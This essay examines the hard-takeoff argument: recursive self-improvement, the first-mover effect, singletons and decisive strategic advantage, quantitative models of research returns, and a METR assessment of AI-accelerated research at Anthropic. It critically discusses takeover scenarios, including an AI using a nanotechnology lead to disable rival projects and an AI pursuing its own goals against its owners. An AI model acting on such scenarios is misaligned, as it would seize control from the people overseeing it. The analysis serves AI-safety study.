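# Hard takeoff and the first self-improving AI: could one project decide the future?

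## What the argument says and where it comes from

A hard takeoff is a rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human level to far beyond it in minutes to months, too fast for institutions to react. The idea comes from writers who expected AI to take over AI research. A system good enough at that research would build a better system, which would build a better one still, and so on. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and very rapid progress that results from it is called an intelligence explosion. Some of these writers concluded that the first project to start the process might get so far ahead of all others that the goals of its AI, or of the AI's owners, would determine what happens to everyone else.

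The idea of an intelligence explosion is several decades older than the idea that it would produce a single winner, and an argument for the first does not by itself support the second.

### From Good's machine to seed AI

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good described it as early as 1959, but later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which they usually date to 1965.

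Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He wanted it built soon, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it.

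Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and the next step may be harder than the last. His paragraph is about machines and humanity. It mentions no rival machine or laboratory, and "first" doesn't refer to winning a race. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

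Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), treated the intelligence explosion as an engineering goal. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had coined the term "seed AI". A seed AI is built to improve its own design, so that most of its later ability comes from its own work. In Yudkowsky's description, it understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or can create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology.

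Yudkowsky had already been defending the idea for at least a year. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked him why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy improvements when other kinds of intelligence growth had not. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that each gain in intelligence either yields enough extra efficiency to sustain further gains or does not. He therefore expected sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks, with slow progress only where people were adding computers or adjusting the code. He readily acknowledged that he wasn't certain.

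The writings that followed read more like project documents than forecasts. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) assumed that a seed AI would be the way to get from the world of 2000 to smarter-than-human intelligence. In May of that year, Yudkowsky's announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* advertised 180 kilobytes of text on how to build one. The main design document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), described the machine's intended role as a "Transition Guide", an entity that could develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through to whatever came next. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) started with modest steps. The first milestone was for the parts to work in isolation, and the second was for them to work together to produce a single thought that the programmers had choreographed in advance. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky,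 2002) then recast the theory of mind behind the design as five levels, from code up to deliberation.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a companion to the design document, plainly describes a single winner. "Friendly" AI was Yudkowsky's term for AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. In his default scenario, one seed AI becomes superintelligent and reaches advanced nanotechnology as fast as physics allows. The first such machine would then hold, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", which he called "a direct consequence of the maximum potential speed of self-improvement".

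In that step, Yudkowsky goes from speed to power without addressing how far behind the next project is, whether it has copied anything, or who might interfere. This is partly because he was writing for designers. An engineer who builds a toll bridge assumes more and heavier traffic than anyone expects, and Yudkowsky wanted AI designers likewise to assume a takeoff of weeks or hours and a machine with its own nanotechnology. But he also thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, and he referred readers back to *General Intelligence and Seed AI* for his reasons.

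### The first-mover effect

The fullest early statement of the argument is Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. The draft is dated 31 August 2006. The chapter defines a first-mover effect as the case in which the outcome for intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first reaches some key threshold of intelligence.

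The effect needs two assumptions. The first AI past the threshold must be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly. If it is friendly, it must be able to prevent a hostile AI from being created or doing harm, or protect people in some other way. The strategy depends on the second assumption, which is easy to overlook. If any AI could destroy humanity but none could protect it, a friendly first AI would not settle the outcome, because later AIs could still be dangerous.

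Yudkowsky suggested several candidates for the threshold. It might be the point at which self-improvement becomes self-sustaining, if other projects are so sparse that none gets there before the leader can overcome all opposition. It might be rapid infrastructure, as when one AI solves protein folding three days before another, reaches nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those hours to disable its rival's research. It might also be the capture of a unique resource, as when the first AI to absorb the internet's computers keeps all later AIs from using them. These cases require very different leads, and in the nanotechnology case six hours is enough.

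His historical example was *Homo sapiens*. Chimpanzees are very close to humans in evolutionary terms, yet humans ended up with all the technology because they got there a little earlier. The example is some evidence that small differences in ability can produce total differences in power. It is much weaker evidence about timing, since the human takeover lasted many thousands of years and chimpanzees could not copy what humans were doing.

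Yudkowsky drew the chapter's practical conclusion from classifying strategies by how many people must cooperate. Unanimous strategies fail if even one group defects, and he considered them unworkable. Majoritarian strategies need most people, or most projects, to behave well, and they take decades of political work. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place. He observed that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but far easier than bringing about a global political change.

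Which strategies can work depends on whether there is a first-mover effect. If no single AI can do catastrophic damage and a majority of friendly systems can restrain a minority of hostile ones, safety requires most projects to meet a decent standard. Researchers can learn from each other's successes, and laws can punish carelessness. If there is a first-mover effect, good behaviour by the majority does not help, because a single exception could be the first mover. But one careful project may be enough, if it gets the design right on the first try and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

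Yudkowsky did not calculate how likely this was, though he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not. He argued instead that plans made for slow-growing AI fail catastrophically if there is a first mover, while technical work done for the first-mover case is still useful if AI grows slowly. That reasoning works for technical work but is less convincing for conduct, because people who believe that the first project decides everything have a motive to hurry, and hurrying does harm in either case.

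The question soon mattered to donors. In GiveWell (2011), the charity evaluator's record of a conversation, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky told the programmer and philanthropist Jaan Tallinn that the Singularity Institute's work would be relevant only if a hard takeoff played out roughly as the institute envisioned.

### The 2008 debate and Bostrom's vocabulary

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to their disagreement in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise. Hanson began by restating the argument without any AI in it. An imaginary company, UberTool, spends millions on a set of tools that help improve one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the main improvements to itself, and comes into the open only when its costs are so low that it can enter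 and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He doubted that an AI project would be much different from UberTool, for reasons to do with where innovations come from.

A few days later he listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The gap widens, for instance, if early wins make later ones easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it narrows if information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted all fifteen but disliked the post's title, "Friendliness Factors", and said that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been clearer. He added another factor, "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He focused mostly on this factor and on cumulative advantage.

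The second half of the argument uses terms from his suggested title. A takeoff is local if one project gets far ahead of everyone else, and global if many projects advance together by sharing, selling or copying improvements. The lead is the time by which the most advanced project is ahead of the next.

The term for the end state, "singleton", comes from Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself.

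Bostrom saw advantages in such an order, chiefly that it could end arms races and solve other problems of global coordination. The main risk he saw was that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He drew on the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and mentioned a breakthrough in AI as one of several routes, so he was not predicting a hard takeoff. He wrote that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to prevent others from catching up.

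His book *Superintelligence* (2014) called that kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to permit complete world domination. According to a reader's summary of the book (2020), it treats a head start of months in reaching strong superintelligence as possibly enough for the leader to deal with its rivals and establish a singleton. The head start needed depends on the speed of the takeoff. The book brought the argument to a much wider public, though little in it was new. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* described Bostrom's contribution as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic thought.

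A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity that a project has, whereas a singleton is an order that exists once somebody has used such a capacity or, in some of Bostrom's cases, once everyone has agreed. A large lead may also fall well short of a decisive one. In an abstract listed in *Our research* by Forethought, a group that studies advanced AI, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse consider what the first mover into space might gain. They put the chance of a big but recoverable lead at about 85%, and the chance that growth in space enables a decisive strategic advantage at about 5%.

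### Speed and locality

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the term "hard takeoff", which covers both how fast AI improves and how many projects take part. The entry on AI takeoff at LessWrong, an online forum where a good deal of the discussion took place, contrasts a soft takeoff, in which AI improves itself over years or decades, with a hard one that lasts minutes, days or months. The entry also describes a hard takeoff as a local increase in capability, which is a claim about the number of projects. *Creating Friendly AI* gives the duration as "days or hours" in its glossary and "weeks or hours" in its table of assumptions, and its default scenario also involves a single machine.

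It is better to use "hard" and "soft" only for speed and to treat locality as a separate question. All four combinations of speed and locality are possible.

| | Local: one party gets far ahead | Global: many parties advance together |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | One seed AI rises to superintelligence in hours or weeks while other projects stay roughly where they were. | Software copies of human brains do the world's skilled work, and the whole economy doubles every month to every year. |
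| **Slow** | *Homo sapiens* outstrips every related species over many thousands of years. | Farming, and later industry, spread from their first adopters to much of the world. |

The fast and global case comes from Hanson's work in the late 1990s on an economy in which computers can run scanned human brains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used it to distinguish a general economic speed-up from an intelligence explosion. Change in Hanson's world would be extremely fast by any historical standard, though a doubling time of a year is still slower than a hard takeoff in the strict sense. No single firm or machine could decide the future, because its suppliers, customers and competitors would all be speeding up too. People could fare badly in such a world, and a single careful project would not be enough to prevent that.

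The entry for farming and industry relies on Hanson's view that both transitions left much smaller gaps between competitors than earlier ones had, mainly because information leaked more easily. Both entries in the slow row are analogies that don't involve AI. For an AI takeoff to be slow and local, one project would have to stay ahead for years while the rest of the world watched, copied its methods and hired away its staff. A fast takeoff makes staying ahead easier because rivals have less time, but it doesn't guarantee a local outcome, since two projects can take off a week apart, or one can sell its improvements as it makes them.

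### The argument in five premises

The steps below are a reconstruction of the argument. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom presented it as this list, and each gave some of the steps far more attention than others.

1. **Self-improvement feeds on itself.** AI that is better at AI research produces still better AI, and the returns do not fade so quickly that the process stalls. This is Good's thesis.
2. **It runs fast compared with the leader's lead.** The leading project gets from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it before the next project can begin the same climb, or at least before that project has got far.
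3. **The gains stay mostly inside the project.** Rivals do not steal, buy, copy or independently rediscover enough of the improvements to keep up.
4. **Greater capability can be turned into control.** Superiority at research, planning, persuasion or engineering gives the project power over the physical world, and over other people's ability to resist, that amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.
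5. **The leader, or its AI, uses that control and nobody prevents it.** Rival firms, governments and the project's own staff all fail to stop it, or do not try in time.

From these it follows that the goals of one project, or of one machine, decide what happens next.

The second premise depends on the ratio between the length of the takeoff and the leader's head start, so the speed of the takeoff alone cannot settle it. A two-year takeoff would satisfy the premise if the nearest rival were five years behind. A one-week takeoff might not if the rival were a day behind, unless the leader reached some threshold along the way that allowed it to shut the rival down at once, as in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example. Locality depends on the second and third premises together.

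The fifth premise covers two different stories. In one, people stay in charge of the AI and use it to get what they want. In the other, the AI acts on goals of its own, and its nominal owners lose along with everyone else. Having control also doesn't have to mean using it. Yudkowsky insisted in 2001 that a machine might have absolute physical power and refuse to use it, or use it only in ways that nobody would find obnoxious. His favoured possibility was a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would work as a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space, making it impossible to harm people without their consent and otherwise leaving them free. A Sysop would still be a singleton, and one project's design would still have decided the future.

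The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave every premise a probability of 80%, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion only about 33%. But the premises are not independent. A very fast takeoff leaves less time for secrets to leak and for governments to respond, so evidence for the second premise also supports the third and the fifth. Multiplying five separate guesses therefore probably understates the conclusion's probability. Yudkowsky made roughly the opposite mistake in 2001, when he treated evidence of rapid self-improvement as if it also established the other premises.

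If one of its premises is false, this argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. One project might come to dominate with little or no self-improvement because it owned most of the world's chips, or because a government had merged all its competitors into it. A singleton could also form by treaty, without a leading project.

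## How self-improvement could speed itself up

The argument's first premise is that each self-improvement speeds up the next. Yudkowsky illustrated this with two equations in a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson. If researchers' ability never changes and they make improvements at a steady rate m, the total improvement after time t is y = mt, a straight line. If each improvement also makes the researchers better, the rate depends on the total improvement so far, so dy/dt = my, and y grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Yudkowsky compared this to the difference between an investor who keeps a constant sum in bonds and one who reinvests the returns in more bonds.

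In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection had improved brains at a roughly steady or slowly rising pace. Human brains, which stayed much the same, had then built up knowledge at a roughly exponential pace. An AI that rewrote its own thinking would use its knowledge to improve the intelligence that produced it. Yudkowsky argued that this feedback loop should either peter out quickly or explode. A gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. He expected the loop to close fully only once an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook.

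One reader pointed out in the comments that the equation has no dividing line between slow and fast growth, because m can take any value. If m is 3% a year, y doubles about every 23 years, and if m is 3% an hour, y doubles in less than a day. The reader therefore asked why Yudkowsky didn't estimate m. Another reader thought that someone who calls the trajectory too complicated to calculate shouldn't call a six-month takeoff unlikely.

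Yudkowsky answered that even if we can't predict how fast AI will progress, its speed will probably not be one people can comfortably react to, because such speeds are a small part of all possible speeds. This assumes that nothing pulls the speed of AI progress towards the human pace. The second reader disputed this because people will do all the early work on AI, and even a very capable system will depend on the human economy for a while.

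Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky took his dividing line from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

Yudkowsky sketched a scenario for each case. With k below 1, an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself might gain only log(w). Reinvesting that gain brings it to log(w + log(w)), which is barely more, so the gains soon level off. With k slightly above 1, AI adds to the ordinary compound growth of the world economy, a view he attributed to Hanson. With k well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. His main evidence for a high k was that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*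 as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It suggests that returns on natural selection did not fall sharply on the way to human intelligence, but it is weak evidence about how hard human or AI engineers will find further steps.

Yudkowsky hoped only to learn whether k, the average number of further improvements that each self-improvement triggers, is below 1, near 1 or far above 1. He declined to forecast numbers because nobody understands the possible designs of minds well enough. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, understood neutrons well enough to calculate that its chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks.

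The pile also shows that k measures the return on each round but not how long the round takes. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the reaction took two minutes to double because it depended on a small share of neutrons that come out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the rounds would have been much shorter, and the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### The condition for acceleration

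Later writers replaced k with a quantity they could try to measure. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define r, the returns to research, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. "Software" means everything apart from the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. It doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking, either because they can run twice as many copies of the AI or because each copy has improved by an equivalent amount.

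Their toy example uses AIs that write research papers. It starts with one AI that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each doubling, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

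The general version takes a few lines. Let R be all the research done so far and S the level of software. By the definition of r, and with suitable units,

S = R^r.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gets proportionally more work out of those chips, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dR/dt = S = R^r.

Dividing by R gives the growth rate of research, R^(r − 1). If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as research accumulates, and R goes to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If r equals 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, the growth rate falls, although software keeps improving without limit.

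The same equations give the length of each doubling. To double S, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The workforce doing that research is twice as large, so the doubling lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Date of the asymptote |
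|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 months | none |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | none |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

There is a dividing line at r = 1, though it is less dramatic than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. If r is slightly above or below 1, growth looks exponential for a long time. Progress continues even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down. They say this is in the same range as the current yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined.

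The speed at the start matters as much as r. Eth and Davidson also consider a case where r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days, which gives about 30 doublings in the first year. By the formula above, the first ten would take about six weeks, compared with more than six months if r were 1.2 and the first doubling took a month. A hard takeoff is therefore possible with r somewhat below 1 and not guaranteed with r slightly above 1.

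AI self-improvement could start fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. This assumes that AI matching human experts would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, but it may need far more. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such AI might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, so ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect this thinking time to fall quickly, and guess that doubling times would drop from about six months to one or two.

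Other feedback loops could add to the software loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give a more general condition for acceleration, drawing on mathematical work by the economists Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. A feedback loop accelerates if its outputs can become new inputs and if doubling the cumulative inputs more than doubles the outputs. When several loops run together, their r values add up, and progress accelerates if the total is greater than 1. Better chips and more chip factories would each increase the total. Davidson and his coauthors put the chance that software alone would accelerate at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

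World population is an example of a loop that did accelerate. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, as more people produced more ideas for feeding people. Population growth has since slowed, which shows that such a phase can end.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if this loop and the technological ones are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. So growth could become explosive even if software research alone would slow down. But six years is far too long for a hard takeoff, and one project would struggle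 to monopolize a loop that runs through the whole economy.

### What the estimates of r say

Economists and AI researchers can estimate r before AI automates research, because human researchers have been improving software for decades. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. From 2012 to 2022, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that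 solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson add a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, but warn readers to treat it with particular caution.

They then make two adjustments. The estimates leave out most of the gains from work done on a model after its main training, and also leave out entirely new abilities. Each of these might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But they lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, while the chips would be fixed in a software intelligence explosion. In a footnote, they reluctantly give a 30% to 60% probability that software progress would accelerate in this way if hardware stayed constant and people did not intervene. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are large enough to determine the answer.

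Later estimates still don't place r clearly above or below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several. Davidson and Houlden estimate 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill estimate about 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models, but only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, use Ho and Whitfill's figures. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

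Most of these studies measure how much compute developers need to train a model. But the loop depends on how much they need to run one, since that determines how many artificial researchers the chips can support. Tadepalli's estimate, the newest, is mainly about running models. It assumes that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading laboratories grew almost 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In the simple model above, an r of 1.07 would make each doubling only about 4% shorter than the last.

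Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad argue that diminishing returns will keep self-improvement from accelerating for long. Good ideas become harder to find, and fields from chip design to drug development have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. Eth and Davidson include this pattern in their model. Even with r at 2, each doubling of software takes about 1.4 times as much new research as the previous one. The objection succeeds only if returns diminish steeply enough to bring r below 1.

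Thorstad also points to areas such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains that such comparisons depend on the scale used. Chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength that gives the odds of winning, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially on the basic measure. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Eth and Davidson, on the other side of the debate, face the same difficulty. They define a doubling of software by its effect on AI's ability to do research, and they admit that this unit is unclear until AI is doing the research.

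The part of Thorstad's objection that still stands is that r may not stay at its estimated value. The estimates come from a period when researchers kept reaching new scales of computing power, each with its own easy discoveries. With a fixed stock of chips, there would be no new scales to reach, and r could fall below 1 soon after the process began.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The equations so far assume that AI does all the research and that researchers are interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that the second assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord makes the related criticism that a model in which software only adds workers describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He still regards the model as something like a lower bound, because those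 workers could also try to make AI smarter.

In Tadepalli's model, people do the research tasks that AI cannot, and AI progress takes two forms. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

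How much a few human-only tasks would slow research depends on whether more work on other tasks can make up for them. When AI can do 95% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 5% and, as Eth and Davidson note, give them 20 times as much effort. If research needs every task in fixed proportion, it can then go at most 20 times faster, however much AI labour there is. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli takes as a baseline, the limit works out at about 2,200 times. Estimates of how well tasks can substitute for one another vary so much that his range includes both cases.

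The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks, so the speed of automation matters more than whether AI ever takes over the last task. Tadepalli infers that speed from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Expressed in the same form as r, where a value above 1 is fast enough, his estimate is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency, at 1.07, is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws of all the uncertain quantities, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

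Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Both results depend on that condition, and there is little evidence about whether it will hold. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate. Tadepalli's calculation extrapolates from tasks with measured completion times, but choosing a research direction or recognising a flawed result may not follow the same trend.

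### The time each generation takes

In the simple model, every improvement takes effect as soon as it is found. In practice, a developer first has to design, train and test a new system, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether there can be a vertical asymptote.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date is also finite, however large the individual improvements are. An asymptote, where improvement grows without limit as a fixed date approaches, requires generations to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total time is finite. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, so an endless series of them could finish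 by then. Shrinking towards zero isn't enough by itself, because the total time for generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit.

Bigger improvements cannot make up for generations that shorten too slowly to produce an asymptote. In one of Ord's examples, ability grows by an enormous and rapidly rising factor each generation, but the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and there is no asymptote. Another example does reach an asymptote, even though each generation adds only a small and shrinking amount, with the nth generation taking 1/n^1.01 units of time.

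Nobody expects ability to become infinite in the real world. Growth can be faster than exponential without heading to infinity at a finite time, and Ord thinks this is more likely. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation would take less time, moving from human towards machine speed, and the growth rate would climb. Once generations could not get any shorter, growth would settle into a fast exponential, until ability approached its limit and levelled off. He stresses that this could still be dangerous. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

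His analysis also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognise in advance. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it still might not be heading for an asymptote. That depends on the whole future course of growth, which can't be determined from a few months of measurements.

Eth and Davidson discuss long training runs as a separate obstacle and suggest ways around it. Developers could rely more on methods that need little training, such as giving an existing model better instructions and tools. They could also use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, the next run can take a third of the time and still provide ten times as much effective training. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as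 long as the last, an unlimited number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. In Davidson's toy model, the need to retrain would make the transition from the first fully automated AI research to strongly superhuman AI take up to about three times as long.

Efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to build better systems, so r has to exceed 1 by a wider margin. The shortening also has to stop somewhere, and Ord expects every kind of loop to have a minimum length. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the tools and instructions around it, but he thinks these would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Chan and colleagues also mention repeatedly improving a single model after its main training, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

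As long as large gains require training runs of weeks or months, a takeoff in hours or days, like the one Yudkowsky described in 2001, is hard to reconcile with how developers build AI. A takeoff in months would fit, because a few generations of AI could be enough if each were much better than the last. Similarly, Fermi's pile would still have run away on delayed neutrons, though far more slowly than on prompt ones.

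### How far software can improve

Every model of this kind fails eventually. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them is the best, so r must eventually reach zero. The argument about a first self-improving AI depends on how much improvement is possible before then.

Eth and Davidson roughly estimate how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing it with human learning. A common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second, or 10^24 over the roughly 30 years (10^9 seconds) it takes to become a productive adult. In early 2025 the largest AI training runs used close to 10^26. A training method as efficient as human learning would have needed about a hundredth of that computing power, which equals six or seven doublings of efficiency. Eth and Davidson expect the gap to be much wider by the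 time AI can do all AI research, because training runs keep growing. They also see no reason to think that human intelligence is near the maximum, since humans are merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

This is reasonable evidence that the limit on software isn't exactly at the human level, but weaker evidence of how far away the limit is. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out the long evolutionary search whose results a newborn's brain already contains. It also measures only how much computation learning takes, not how much more intelligent a system could become on the same chips.

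Progress could stop well below the physical limit for other reasons. Ord mentions the limits of neural networks as a type of program, gaps in the available training data, and flaws in the AI that starts the process. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics and programming. AI research is unusually well suited to this, because an AI can make a change, run a test and see whether the result is better. Chan and colleagues note that feedback in biology may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Ord doubts that more computing power alone would help much where there is no clean way to score an answer. A software intelligence explosion could therefore end with an AI far better than any human at improving software, but no better than people at some other things it would need to do to gain control.

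## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research. By late 2026, direct evidence had also come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was using AI to do part of its research. From 12 August to 29 October, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, examined the company's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought much of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

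Anthropic gave METR figures on the stages of training, computing power and its internal models' test scores, along with its own forecasts and interviews with staff. The scores covered three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic combines each model's test scores into a single number, using its own version of an index that Epoch AI developed. The method, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on the same scale, so models that took different tests can be compared. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before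 a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

The slope after October 2025 is 1.9 times the slope before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models gained as much in the past year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the other evidence, is less precise. It covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Some of its team disagreed. "Twice as fast" also depends on the index's scale, because nobody knows whether a point means the same amount of progress at every level.

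### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

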